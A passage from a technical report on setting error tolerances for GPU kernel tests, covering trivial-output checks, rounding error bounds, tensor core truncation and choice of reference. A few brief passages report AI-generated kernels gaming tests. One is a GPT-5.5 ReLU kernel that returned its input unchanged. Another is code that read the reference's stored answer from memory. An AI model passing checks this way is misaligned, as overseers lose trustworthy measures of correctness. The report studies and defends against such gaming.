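Building thousands of mutants is a research project, but a tester can catch the worst thresholds in a few lines of code. The method is to run the proposed check on outputs that are obviously wrong and reject the threshold if any of them passes. The tester needs only the reference output and the test inputs. Four trivial outputs cover much of what went wrong in the cases above:

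- All zeros, which pass when atol is larger than the outputs.
- The mean of the reference output in every element, which passes when the outputs vary too little.
- A copy of the input, if it has the right shape, which passes when the operation does nothing to the test data. GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so returning the input unchanged was exactly right, and it scored a 374-fold speedup.
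- The reference multiplied by a wrong factor, which imitates a missing or incorrect scale.

A reference output multiplied by 1 + s, with s positive, passes if s ≤ rtol + atol/R, where R is the largest reference magnitude. The right-hand side is the largest uniform scaling error that passes. The tester should choose a factor that represents an unacceptable error, such as 1.05 if a 5% error would matter.

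For the softmax over 393,216 elements, the results are:

| Output | atol = rtol = 10^-2 | atol = rtol = 10^-4 | PyTorch fp32 default | atol = 10^-8, rtol = 10^-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Mean (2.5 × 10^-6) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Reference × 2 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Reference × 384 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Copy of the input | fails | fails | fails | fails |

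The factor of 384 corresponds to the kernel that normalized each stretch of 1,024 elements separately. Only the last column gives a usable threshold, which can detect uniform scaling errors down to about 0.35%.

If a trivial output passes, the tester should repeat the comparison with both tolerances set to zero. An output that still passes is exactly right for those inputs, as with ReLU on positive numbers or tasks that always return zeros, so the tester has to change the inputs or the task. Otherwise, the tester can lower the tolerance as long as correct kernels still pass. Zero tolerance would reject every trivial output that differs from the reference, but it would also reject most correct kernels, so testing trivial outputs can only set an upper limit on the tolerance. If correct kernels need a tolerance above that limit, no setting works for that operation on those inputs.

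Recording how narrowly a trivial output failed also helps. In the first draft of DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 tasks based on recommendation models, Agarwal and colleagues found one task whose largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the bf16 tolerance. Zeros failed, but a slightly different random seed or tensor size might have let them pass. After they changed how the tasks generate their data, the smallest ratio of largest output to tolerance was 38.9.

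*HPCAgent-Bench* extends the idea by applying 17 kinds of corruption to every kernel's double-precision output and counting how many pass. Its tolerance accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs in one setting and 7.0% in another. Adding a check on the whole output reduced the second figure to at most 3.2%. Corrupting an output takes much less work than altering and recompiling a kernel, but the corruptions may not resemble the errors that real bugs cause.

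The trivial-output test is a weak check for faults that leave most of the output intact. A threshold can reject all four trivial outputs and still accept a sum with one missing term, or the hinge-loss kernel with its targets on the wrong axis. Faults that the test inputs never trigger also go undetected.

A loose tolerance can also accept an output that is only partly trivial. One KernelBench task computes running products along rows of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. An all-zero output fails because the first few products are large, but after a few dozen numbers the product is far below 10^-3. At that tolerance, a kernel could pass by computing only the start of each row and filling the rest with zeros. A general list of trivial outputs won't include this one, but a tester who knows the operation can add it.

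Some kernels return exactly the right numbers without computing them, so even a tolerance of zero would accept them. The Stanford lab describes generated code that did nothing but passed because the test read its output from the memory where the reference had just stored the correct answer. METR removed a similar solution after noticing that it was far too fast.

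## How much rounding error a correct kernel can make

Testing trivial outputs gives an upper limit on the tolerance. The lower limit is the largest error that a correct kernel can make on the test inputs. For a matrix product, a standard formula gives that error from the number of terms summed, the sum of their absolute values, and the accumulator's unit roundoff.

### From one rounding to a long sum

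Rounding a number z to the nearest value in a format gives

fl(z) = z(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u,

where u is the format's unit roundoff. The formula holds unless z overflows or is so small that the format has fewer significant bits for it.

In a dot product, each product x_i y_i picks up one such factor when the kernel rounds it and another in every addition it goes through. With three products added from left to right, the computed result is

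x₁y₁(1 + ε₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₂y₂(1 + ε₂)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₃y₃(1 + ε₃)(1 + δ₃),

where the ε's come from the multiplications and the δ's from the two additions. In a sum of n products, no term has more than n factors. By a standard result, which Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, take as their starting point, the product of n factors differs from 1 by at most

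γ_n = nu / (1 − nu), provided that nu < 1.

When nu is small, γ_n is almost equal to nu. The error of the whole dot product is therefore

|computed − exact| ≤ γ_n × Σ|x_i y_i|.

The right-hand side sums the magnitudes of the terms because each term has its own relative error, and these errors may remain even when two large terms of opposite sign cancel.

The sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bf16 comes very close to this limit. It has three additions and no multiplications, so the bound is γ₃ × 259, or about 3.07. The left-to-right loop returned 256 instead of 259, an error of 3, because each addition rounded back down to 256.

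### Cancellation

Dividing the bound by the size of the exact result gives a bound on the relative error:

relative error ≤ γ_n × Σ|x_i y_i| / |Σ x_i y_i|.

If all the terms have the same sign, the fraction is 1, so the relative error is at most γ_n. If they cancel, the fraction has no upper limit.

Adding −258 to the end of the four-number list makes the exact sum 1. A bf16 loop that adds from left to right has a running total of 256 before the last addition and returns −2, while a loop that adds from right to left returns 2. Both kernels are correct if the precision plan permits a bf16 accumulator. Accepting −2 against a reference of 1 would require an rtol of at least 3, but any rtol of 1 or more also accepts an output of all zeros.

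The running total was already wrong by 3 before the final subtraction. That error is small compared with 256 but large compared with the correct result, 1. The subtraction itself adds no error, since 256 − 258 is exactly −2. Higham and Mary note that subtracting two numbers within a factor of two of each other is always exact. An fp32 accumulator would get this sum right, but similar errors occur in fp32 when the terms are millions of times larger than the result.

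No fixed rtol is therefore safe for a sum whose terms can cancel. The absolute tolerance has to cover the error instead, and how large it must be depends on Σ|x_i y_i|, which changes with the inputs and the length of the sum. Shi likewise concludes that if a fixed pair of tolerances accepts every correct output on the input with the largest rounding error, it is too loose on the input with the smallest, by the ratio between the two errors.

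### The effect of summation order

A term's error depends on how many additions it goes through, so the bound depends on the order of the sum. For n terms, the largest number of additions for any one term is:

- n − 1 in a sequential sum, where the first term goes through every addition.
- about b + n/b − 2 in a blocked sum, which adds each block of b terms separately and then adds the block totals. With 4,096 terms in blocks of 64, this is 126.
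- log₂ n in a pairwise (tree) sum when n is a power of two. With 4,096 terms, this is 12.

Replacing n in γ_n with the relevant count gives the bound for that order, with one more if the kernel also rounds the products.

A precision plan usually doesn't specify the summation order, so the tester has to use the sequential bound, which covers every possible order. A tester who knows that all acceptable kernels sum in blocks can use a much smaller bound.

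### Why typical errors are smaller

The error can be as large as γ_n × Σ|x_i y_i| only if every rounding error has its maximum size and pushes the result in the same direction. Usually some operations round up and others round down. If n errors of similar size have random signs, their total typically grows in proportion to √n instead of n.

Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb when Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem. They treated the rounding errors as independent random variables with a mean of zero and replaced γ_n with

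γ̃_n(λ) = exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is close to λ√n u when that quantity is small. The tester chooses λ according to how certain the bound has to be. In Higham and Mary's *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels with Random Data* (2020), the error of a sequential sum stays below about λ√n u × Σ|terms| with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). That is 73% for λ = 2, 97.8% for λ = 3 and 99.93% for λ = 4.

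The 2020 version is stronger in two ways. It requires only that each error average zero whatever the earlier errors were, not that the errors be independent. Its probability of failure also doesn't grow with n. In the 2019 version that probability was n times larger, so λ = 4 gave no guarantee for a sum of 4,096 terms. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) gives almost the same bound for dot products.

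These probabilities describe a model of rounding, not repeated runs of a kernel. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the model's assumptions hold for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. For ordinary rounding to nearest, *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) still treats the √n bound as a rule of thumb.

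### When rounding errors don't average out

Repeated values are the simplest way to break the rule. In an example from Shi, a kernel multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512 and adds the results. In bf16, this number rounds to 1 + 4/512, so each term is too large by 1/512 and the sum is too large by exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a tolerance of only 1.42, so every correct kernel would fail on this input. The errors are not independent because they all come from one rounding, whose result the kernel uses 4,096 times. A tensor filled with a single value, a common choice for a quick test, can produce this kind of error.

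Rounding errors can also all have the same sign when a running total grows so large that adding the next term rounds back to the same total. This stopped the bf16 loop of 1,024 ones at 256, an error of 768, which is six times the √n estimate of 128. Connolly (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding*, calls this stagnation. Stochastic rounding avoids it because some of the additions round up.

In other cases, the √n estimate is too large. Higham and Mary summed random fp32 numbers and divided the error by Σ|terms|. This ratio grew roughly as √n for numbers between 0 and 1, but it was much smaller and hardly changed with n for numbers between −1 and 1.

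The difference arises because each addition makes an error proportional to the running total. The final error is approximately Σ T_i δ_i, where T_i is the total after i terms and δ_i is the relative rounding error of the addition that produced it. T_i grows in proportion to i when the terms are positive but stays near √i when they average zero, which makes the rounding errors smaller. Higham and Mary used this to design a more accurate matrix multiplication, which shifts the rows of one matrix to have a mean of zero and corrects the result afterwards.

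Kernel tests often use standard normal inputs, which have a mean of zero. A kernel's errors on such inputs can be much smaller than its errors on positive data.

### A worked example with 4,096 terms

In an example matrix multiplication, each output is a dot product of K = 4,096 terms. The inputs are standard normal numbers stored in bf16, the accumulator is fp32, and the kernel stores the output in bf16. The product of two bf16 numbers fits exactly in fp32, so rounding happens only in the additions and the final store.

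The product of two standard normal numbers has an average magnitude of 2/π, or about 0.64, so Σ|x_i y_i| over 4,096 products is about 2,600. Each product has a standard deviation of 1, so their sum typically has a magnitude of about √4,096 = 64. Σ|x_i y_i| is therefore about 40 times as large as a typical result, which means that even ordinary random inputs involve considerable cancellation.

The errors for a result between 64 and 128 are then:

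- **Accumulation, worst case:** 4,096 × 2^-24 × 2,600, or about 0.6.
- **Accumulation, √n scale:** 64 × 2^-24 × 2,600, or about 0.01.
- **Store in bf16:** up to half the spacing of 0.5, or 0.25.

Storing the result is therefore the main source of error unless the additions come close to their worst case. A test must cover all its outputs at once, so it needs a larger λ than a single sum does. For a million outputs and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm under the model, λ is about 7.5. This raises the accumulation allowance to 0.075 and the total to about 0.33, compared with about 0.9 using the worst-case bound. For comparison, leaving out one product changes the result by 0.64 on average.

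The actual accumulation error is smaller still, because the terms average zero. In round-to-nearest arithmetic, δ_i is typically about 0.4u, so Σ T_i δ_i is typically about 0.3nu, or 0.00007. Two correct kernels with different summation orders will therefore usually store the same bf16 number. For results between 64 and 128, the two kernels' values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary in roughly one output in 5,000, and the stored numbers then differ by a full spacing of 0.5.

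A correct kernel can fail PyTorch's default bf16 test because of a few outputs near zero, where the terms almost completely cancelled. Among a million results with a standard deviation of 64, the smallest is likely to be around 0.0001 in magnitude, which is comparable to the accumulation error. For an output that small, the test allows an error of little more than its atol of 0.00001.

### The same sum with a bf16 accumulator

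If the accumulator is bf16 instead of fp32, u is 65,536 times as large. The next table gives the accumulation error for both formats, using the same inputs and leaving out the final store:

| Order of summation | Additions per term, at most | fp32, worst case | fp32, √n scale | bf16, worst case | bf16, √n scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4,095 | 0.64 | 0.010 | no bound | 650 |
| Blocks of 64 | 126 | 0.020 | 0.0017 | 2,500 | 114 |
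| Pairwise | 12 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 128 | 35 |

The sequential bf16 sum has no worst-case bound because nu is 16, and the formula for γ_n requires nu to be below 1. Higham notes in *Numerical Stability of Algorithms* that nu reaches 1 at 256 terms in bf16 and 2,048 in fp16. The loop of ones also stopped at 256 because, at that length, half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values near the running total equals a single term.

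Most of the bf16 bounds are larger than the typical result of 64, so a tolerance based on them would accept almost any output. The typical error of the sequential sum is much smaller, about 5 by the same estimate of 0.3nu. But that is still 7% of a typical result, several times what PyTorch's default rtol of 1.6% allows.

A bf16 accumulator's error is much larger when the inputs are all positive. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, as in many KernelBench tasks, the exact sum is about 1,024, but a sequential bf16 accumulator stops at 256 because no product is large enough to move it to the next bf16 number. An fp32 accumulator does not have this problem with the same sum.

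### Tensor cores truncate

The formulas above assume that every addition rounds to nearest, but tensor cores truncate. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify the order in which they add numbers or how they round. In *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (2021), Fasi, Higham and colleagues worked out the rules by running carefully chosen numbers through three generations of GPUs.

Their tests showed that the products are exact. To find out how the tensor core rounds sums, they added three quarters of the fp32 spacing at 2 to the number 2. Rounding to nearest would give the next fp32 number above 2, but the tensor core returned 2. With both signs reversed it returned −2, so the hardware drops the extra bits.

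The hardware does this to each term before adding, as it shifts the terms to the exponent of the largest one, which has three effects:

- **Small terms can disappear.** On the V100, adding 1 and four copies of 2^-24 returned 1, in whichever position the 1 stood. The exact sum, 1 + 2^-22, is an fp32 number.
- **The error depends on the largest term, not on the result.** Adding 1 and −1 + 2^-24 on the V100 returned 2^-23, twice the exact value. Ordinary fp32 addition would have been exact.
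- **A larger input can give a smaller output.** Adding four copies of 2^-24 to 1 − 2^-24 returned 1 + 2^-23, but adding them to 1 returned 1.

This differs from true rounding toward zero, which never increases a result's magnitude. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) shows that the two oldest generations return 2 for 2 − 2^-40.

Newer GPUs keep more bits and add more products at once. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of 11 GPUs and corrected them until they matched the hardware bit for bit on large sets of random inputs. For 16-bit inputs and fp32 output, they found:

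| GPU | Products added at once | Fraction bits kept while adding |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (fp16 only) | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

All of these GPUs also truncate the group's total when they convert it to fp32. With fp8 inputs, some chips keep far fewer bits (see the section on low-precision formats).

Truncation can lose almost a full spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers, while rounding to nearest loses at most half. It also rounds a sum of positive terms down at every step, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps and the √n rule no longer applies. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) extends the probabilistic theory to errors with a non-zero mean, but the tester needs a model of the bias to use it.

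Shi instead uses a worst-case bound for tensor cores. If the hardware adds b products at a time, the bound is (K + 2K/b) × 2u × Σ|x_i y_i|, with K/b rounded up. In the worked example with b = 16, this is about 1.4, compared with 0.64 for rounding to nearest. Before testing kernels on a GPU, Shi measures the accumulation error on positive inputs. The results are biased toward zero on both GPUs in the study. The fitted values of b are 8 for an A100 and 16 for a newer Blackwell GPU, which agrees with Khattak and Mikaitis.

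An earlier version of Shi's bound counted only one loss per block. In a stress test with one large product and many tiny ones, the error reached 1.97 times that bound because the hardware dropped each tiny product separately.

The bias rarely matters for a bf16 output. If all 4,096 products were positive and added up to 2,600, truncating the running total 256 times would lose about 0.015, while adjacent bf16 values near 2,600 are 16 apart. In an fp32 output, however, the same loss would be more than four times the error that PyTorch's default rtol allows.

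### Approximate functions

A dot product uses only multiplication and addition. Softmax, activation functions and normalization also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which GPUs often approximate. The error of these approximations can depend on the argument.

Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, computes e^z by default as 2 raised to the power z × log₂e, because the hardware has a fast instruction for powers of two. Rounding the exponent changes it by an amount proportional to |z|, which causes a relative error of about u|z| in the result. Shi therefore allows a relative error of (4 + 2|z|)u for this version of the function. At z = −20, the allowance for a single call is 44u, or 2.6 × 10^-6, which is twice PyTorch's default rtol for fp32. For Triton's fast fp32 division, Shi allows 4u, compared with u for a correctly rounded division.

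Some functions also contain a hidden cancellation. A common formula for the GELU activation is 0.5z(1 + tanh(w)), where w depends on z. At z = −5, tanh(w) is so close to −1 that the exact value of 1 + tanh(w) is about 9.2 × 10^-8. The nearest values fp32 arithmetic can produce for this sum are 6.0 × 10^-8 and 11.9 × 10^-8. Even with a perfectly rounded tanh, the output is wrong by 30%, although its absolute error is only about 7 × 10^-8. Shi therefore makes the allowance for GELU proportional to |z| rather than to the function's value.

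Very small results also need an absolute tolerance. The exact sigmoid of −90 is about 10^-39, but a correct fp32 implementation may return 0 because the intermediate value e^90 overflows.

To check these allowances, Shi ran each function on about four million inputs and compared the results with fp64. The largest GPU error was 80% of its allowance. On the CPU, PyTorch's fp32 square root failed to return the nearest value in 17% of about 65,000 samples, although it should be correctly rounded.

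### Normalization can amplify small errors

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a row and divides by its spread:

y = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero, often 10^-5. (RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and uses the mean of the squares instead of the variance.) Any error in x − mean is also divided by the square root. In a row with a variance of 1, it stays the same size. In a row with almost no variance, the kernel multiplies it by up to 1/√ε, or 316 when ε is 10^-5.

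Suppose every element of a row has the same value near 1,000, where the spacing of fp32 numbers is about 0.00006. The exact output is 0. If rounding shifts the computed mean by one spacing, the kernel returns 0.00006 × 316, or about 0.02. With a variance of 1, the same error in the mean would change the output by only 0.00006.

The way a kernel computes the variance can make this much worse. Some kernels subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which needs only one pass over the data. For values near 1,000 with a variance of 1, both terms are near one million, where adjacent fp32 numbers are 0.06 apart. An error of that size changes the variance by 6% and the output by 3%. Subtracting the mean from each value before squaring avoids this cancellation, so the precision plan should state which method is acceptable.

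Shi measured the tolerance that correct implementations of RMSNorm's backward pass need with bf16 data and a PyTorch reference. They needed atol = rtol = 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs, but 0.125, or 20 times as much, on rows whose mean square was close to ε. In a wider test of normalization kernels on such rows, a fixed tolerance of 10^-2 rejected 24% of correct runs and PyTorch's defaults rejected 47%.

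Leaving such rows out of the test would avoid the false alarms but could miss bugs. Suppose a kernel adds ε after taking the square root instead of before. If the variance is 1, the output changes by less than one part in 100,000, too little for a bf16 test to detect. If the variance equals ε, the output changes by about 41%. Zhang and colleagues multiply their inputs by 0.01 partly to catch such bugs. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1, this reduces the variance from 0.083 to 0.0000083, just below the usual ε.

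## Choosing the reference to compare against

The bounds in the previous section limit the distance between a kernel's output and the exact result. A test measures the distance between the kernel's output and the reference's output, and the reference has rounding errors of its own. If v is the exact result, k the kernel's output and r the reference's output, then

k − r = (k − v) − (r − v).

When the kernel's error and the reference's error have opposite signs, their sizes add up, and the threshold has to cover both. If the two programs round in the same places, their errors partly cancel, and the test can miss an error they share.

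### Three kinds of reference

| Reference | How the tester computes it | What the threshold has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Same-format | Run the PyTorch operation in the kernel's own format | The kernel's error, every rounding inside the reference, and both final stores |
| Unrounded | Convert the inputs to fp32 or fp64, compute there, and keep the result as it is | The kernel's error, including its final store |
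| Rounded | Compute in fp64 and round the result once to the output format | The kernel's error before its store, plus a full spacing wherever the two stores round in different directions |

Suppose the exact result is 259.01 and the output format is bf16, whose values are 2 apart near 259. A correct kernel whose accumulator is off by up to 0.02 may output either 258 or 260. If the reference is the unrounded 259.01, these outputs are off by 1.01 and 0.99, so a tolerance of 1.02 accepts both and rejects 262, which is off by 2.99. If the reference is rounded to bf16, it becomes 260, and the tolerance has to be 2 to accept 258, which means it also accepts 262.

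A rounded reference is still convenient, because both outputs have the same format and usually agree exactly. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, used one to test 24 small kernels, 9 with deliberate bugs. A CPU program computed each operation in fp64 and rounded the result to fp16 or fp32. With fixed absolute tolerances, the check rejected all 9 faulty kernels and none of the 15 correct ones. The bugs caused large errors (one matrix multiplication overwrote its accumulator instead of adding to it), so one extra floating-point spacing of tolerance made little difference. Sarkar also varied the tensor shapes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. The paper leaves comparison with an unrounded fp64 result to future work.

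By default, assert_close rejects tensors in different formats, so it can't compare a bf16 output directly with an unrounded fp64 reference. Converting the output to fp64 avoids this, but PyTorch then applies its default fp64 tolerance of 10^-7, which a bf16 output will almost never meet, so the tester has to set the tolerances explicitly.

The reference must also receive the same rounded inputs as the kernel. If the reference gets fp32 data and the kernel gets a bf16 copy, the measured difference includes the error from rounding the inputs. In the 4,096-term example of the previous section, this error would typically add about 0.14, compared with at most 0.25 from the kernel's final store.

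Whether fp32 is precise enough for the reference depends on the kernel. In the same example, fp32 accumulation typically causes an error of about 0.00007, which is negligible next to the rounding error from a bf16 store. But if the kernel also produces fp32 outputs, the reference's error is as large as the kernel's, and only an fp64 reference removes that error from the comparison. To check whether fp64 is accurate enough, Shi recomputed 40 kinds of output on 20 inputs each with 100-digit arithmetic. The fp64 values differed from the 100-digit results by less than 0.003% of the small margin that Shi's checker reserves for error in the reference.

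### When the reference is less accurate than the kernel

An optimized kernel often rounds fewer times than the PyTorch code it replaces. A typical bf16 normalization kernel computes in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only at the final store, while a reference that runs as a series of bf16 operations rounds after each one.

Shi gives one element of an RMSNorm input gradient as an example:

| Computation | Value | Distance from fp64 |
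|---|---|---|
| fp64 reference | 0.00146491 | – |
| Liger kernel (bf16 output) | 0.00146484 | about 0.01 bf16 spacings |
| PyTorch in bf16 | 0.0018158 | 46 bf16 spacings, or 24% |

The kernel returned the closest bf16 number to the exact result, but it fails PyTorch's default test because its output differs from the bf16 reference by 0.00035 and the test allows 0.00004. Passing on the relative term alone would take an rtol of about 19%. This gradient's formula subtracts one term from another, so cancellation probably magnified the reference's intermediate rounding errors.

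Such failures are common. The PyTorch defaults that rejected 24.0% of correct Liger runs also rejected 22.6% of correct runs for Unsloth, another library of training kernels, and all 480 correct runs of vLLM's Mamba2 kernels. They rejected every correct Liger run in bf16 and fp16 for RMSNorm and rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position. A test that rejects every run can't distinguish faulty kernels from correct ones. Shi counted a mutant as detected only if the check also accepted the correct kernel on the same input, and by that measure the defaults detected none of the 44 vLLM mutants.

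A same-format reference can also hide a fault. An early version of a Liger kernel that fuses a matrix multiplication with a loss function kept the product in the low precision of the inputs. Pull request 1433, merged on 28 September 2026, corrected this. Shi ran both versions on 200 inputs, with tolerances calibrated beforehand on other inputs. Against the same-format PyTorch reference, the test separated the versions (rejected the faulty one and accepted the corrected one) on only 1 input, and it rejected the corrected version on 101. This is probably because the reference rounds the product too. Against fp64, the test separated the versions on 65 inputs but still rejected the corrected version on 82. With a tolerance chosen in hindsight, the fp64 comparison separated them on 129 inputs and never rejected the corrected version.

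The fp64 reference made the fault visible, but the tester still had to find a suitable tolerance. A more precise reference doesn't always make a fixed tolerance better at catching faults. For each Liger operator and format, Shi also set atol = rtol to the smallest value that accepted every correct run on the main test inputs. These tolerances caught 47 of 53 mutants with the same-format reference and 44 with fp64. A correct kernel often matches a same-format reference to the last bit, so the tolerance can be very small. With an unrounded reference, the difference always includes the rounding error from the kernel's final store. On normalization rows with almost no variance, both sets of tolerances wrongly rejected many correct runs, 51% and 49% respectively.

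### Comparing the kernel's error with a baseline's error

FlashAttention is a widely used family of fused kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. Its tests use two references. One computes attention in high precision. The other, a baseline, does the same calculation in plain PyTorch at low precision, and its error determines how much error the kernel may have:

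max |kernel − reference| ≤ 2 × max |baseline − reference| + floor

The factor is 2 in *test_flash_attn.py*, a copy of the FlashAttention-3 tests that Hugging Face distributes with the kernel. It rises to 3 when the test enables softcap, which limits the size of the attention scores. A comment beside the test for variable-length sequences gives the factor as 3, but the code there also uses 2 unless softcap is on. The same rule applies to the gradients, with an extra absolute allowance of 0.0003 when softcap is on.

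The function attention_ref in Hugging Face's test utilities produces both the reference and the baseline outputs. It converts the inputs to fp32 before computing the reference, but leaves them in low precision and changes the order of some operations for the baseline. In the fp8 tests, both versions receive inputs rounded to fp8, and the baseline also rounds an intermediate result to fp8, as the kernel does.

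The rule has clear advantages over a constant threshold. The baseline's error grows with the size of the inputs, the length of the sums and the coarseness of the format, so the threshold adjusts automatically and a tester can use the same line of code for bf16, fp16 and fp8. The rule also accepts a kernel that is more accurate than PyTorch, because it compares both with the high-precision result. Another Hugging Face test of a FlashAttention kernel, however, takes PyTorch's fp16 output as the "golden truth" and limits the largest difference to 10^-2 regardless of the baseline's error.

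A poor baseline, however, makes the threshold too loose. For the single RMSNorm gradient element above, a factor of 2 would allow an error of 0.0007, or 48% of the correct value. Any output between about 0.00076 and 0.00217 would pass, although the actual kernel is accurate to the last bf16 digit. If the baseline's largest error is at least half the largest reference value, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The bf16 loop that stopped at 256 while adding 1,024 ones would be such a baseline, since its error of 768 permits an error of 1,536.

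The rule also doesn't enforce a precision plan. If the plan requires an fp32 intermediate but the baseline rounds that value to bf16, a kernel can round it the same way and stay well within the limit. A tester can reduce both problems by writing the baseline to follow the plan, as the fp8 test does, and by testing the trivial outputs from earlier in this report against the resulting threshold.

If the baseline's error is zero, then without the floor, the rule would require the kernel to match the reference bit for bit. The baseline is exact in bf16 and fp16 in some of FlashAttention's own tests, because they have only one key (the item that attention compares each query with). Softmax gives that key a weight of 1, so the output is a copy of one input. On very small tensors, a baseline can also have zero measured error by chance, when its output and the reference round to the same numbers.

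The code computes the floor from the reference output. It adds 0.3 to every element, subtracts 0.3, and takes twice the largest change. Each operation rounds to the reference's output format, so the largest change is about half a spacing, and doubling it gives about one spacing. This covers a kernel whose stored value lands on the neighbouring number. For outputs near zero in bf16, the floor is about 0.002. It doesn't shrink for smaller outputs, so if the reference outputs were all scattered around zero with magnitudes below 0.001, a kernel that returned all zeros would pass.

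PyTorch's attention tests handle an exact baseline differently. In a 2024 copy on the code-hosting site GitVerse, the tests set the tolerance to a "fudge factor" times the larger of the measured low-precision error and PyTorch's default tolerance for the format. This prevents a zero tolerance, but the tests still use the default constants, with their weaknesses, whenever the baseline's error is smaller than the default.

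### Accuracy or parity

All of these comparisons assume that the best output is the one closest to the exact result. Sometimes the goal is instead parity, which means rounding the same way as a trusted implementation, even where this reduces accuracy. A developer who replaces one layer of an existing model may want its behaviour to stay the same even if it could be more accurate.

Liger's pull request 986, merged on 23 December 2025, added a rounding step to its kernel for GEGLU, an activation function based on GELU. Hugging Face's implementation rounds an intermediate value to the input format. Liger's kernel had kept that value in higher precision, so its outputs were more accurate but didn't match Hugging Face's. The change was a bug fix if the goal is to match those outputs, but by the standard of accuracy the old version was already correct and the rounding made it slightly worse.

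The choice of reference can change which versions of a kernel a test accepts. Shi replayed the change on 80 inputs. On 74 of them, a calibrated tolerance against the PyTorch reference rejected the old version and accepted the new one. The same procedure with an fp64 reference never produced that result. Shi's own accuracy check accepted both versions on every input.

The two goals don't always conflict. Pull request 92, from August 2024, changed Liger's RMSNorm to convert to fp32 at the same points as the reference. The old version failed Shi's accuracy check on 149 of 160 inputs, and the new version passed on all of them.

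Testing parity is harder than adding one rounding step to an fp64 reference. Two correct kernels can round the intermediate value to different bf16 numbers, so the test has to accept a difference of one full bf16 spacing at that step, along with any later differences it causes. This made Shi's parity check too loose to detect the change in pull request 986.

Copying more of the reference's steps can bring a kernel's output closer to the reference. Modular, a company that builds software for running AI models, documents a kernel that fuses four operations of a gated RMSNorm layer from Hugging Face. The kernel keeps a rounding that fusion would normally remove, so that its output reproduces the reference. This rounding would appear as an error in a comparison against an fp64 reference that omits it, so the precision plan has to state that the kernel keeps it.

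### References that use TF32

A reference with fp32 tensors may have been computed at lower precision. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single global PyTorch setting makes every fp32 matrix multiplication and convolution run on tensor cores in TF32. Any code in the same process can change this setting, and the change isn't visible in the line that computes the reference.

When each output is the sum of 4,096 products of standard normal inputs, rounding the inputs to TF32 typically changes an output by about 0.02. For an output of 64, PyTorch's default fp32 test allows a difference of only 0.00009, so it would reject an accurate fp32 kernel if the reference used TF32. The comparison would also not reveal the rounding errors of a kernel that uses TF32 when its plan requires fp32, because the kernel and the reference would round their inputs in nearly the same way.

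Zhang and colleagues recommend turning TF32 on when timing PyTorch, because practitioners use it and the loss of accuracy is negligible for running neural networks. A tester can still turn it off when computing the reference output. Computing the reference in fp64 also prevents TF32 from reducing its accuracy, since the setting affects only fp32 operations.

### References that fail their own test

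A tester can check a reference before using it by running it once in its normal format and once in fp64, then comparing the two outputs using the proposed tolerance. If they differ by more than the tolerance, the test can reject a kernel for being more accurate than the reference.

Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks in this position, both complete neural networks in fp32, after no CUDA version they generated could pass the official comparison:

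- In 48_Mamba2ReturnY, the reference exponentiates running sums of random parameters, and some outputs reach 10^20. The fp32 output differs from the fp64 output by more than the tolerance in 352 places.
- In 45_UNetSoftmax, softmax layers feed into batch normalization, which magnifies their small errors. The fp32 output is wrong by as much as 0.74 and exceeds the tolerance in 9,379 places. The CUDA version that the official check rejected was closer to the reference than the reference was to its own fp64 version.

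These failures occurred at a tolerance of 10^-2, so more references might fail at KernelBench's later fp32 setting of 10^-4. Du and colleagues conclude that scores on the two tasks are noise. A kernel that repeats PyTorch's operations in the same order could still pass, but this would only show that it matches an inaccurate calculation. Widening the tolerance until the reference passes would not help much, because an error of 0.74 is large for outputs that batch normalization has scaled to a spread of about 1.

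Earlier audits missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues' version of KernelBench includes extra tests for both tasks, because its filter removes only inputs for which the reference returns NaN, infinity or an error message. The Mamba2 code contains a warning in the name of the function that computes the running sums, `segsum_unstable`.

Du and colleagues excluded both tasks from their study. A benchmark maintainer could instead change the parameters or inputs so that the fp32 and fp64 outputs agree. Agreement shows only that rounding error is small on those inputs. If the reference uses the wrong formula, both versions return the same wrong answer.

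## Per-element, magnitude-scaled and aggregate error measures

Comparing a 4,096 × 4,096 output with its reference gives 16.8 million differences, which the test has to reduce to a single pass or fail result. The allclose test requires every element to be within tolerance. Many kernel tests instead compute one number for the whole output, such as a cosine similarity, and compare it with a threshold. Every measure is insensitive to some kinds of fault, so choosing the measure matters as much as choosing the threshold.

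### Definitions

In the formulas below, k_i is the kernel's output at element i, r_i is the reference value, e_i = k_i − r_i is the error, and N is the number of elements. Four measures treat each element separately:

- Maximum absolute error: max |e_i|. An error of 0.01 counts the same whether the correct value is 1,000 or 0.001, so small outputs can be badly wrong and still pass.
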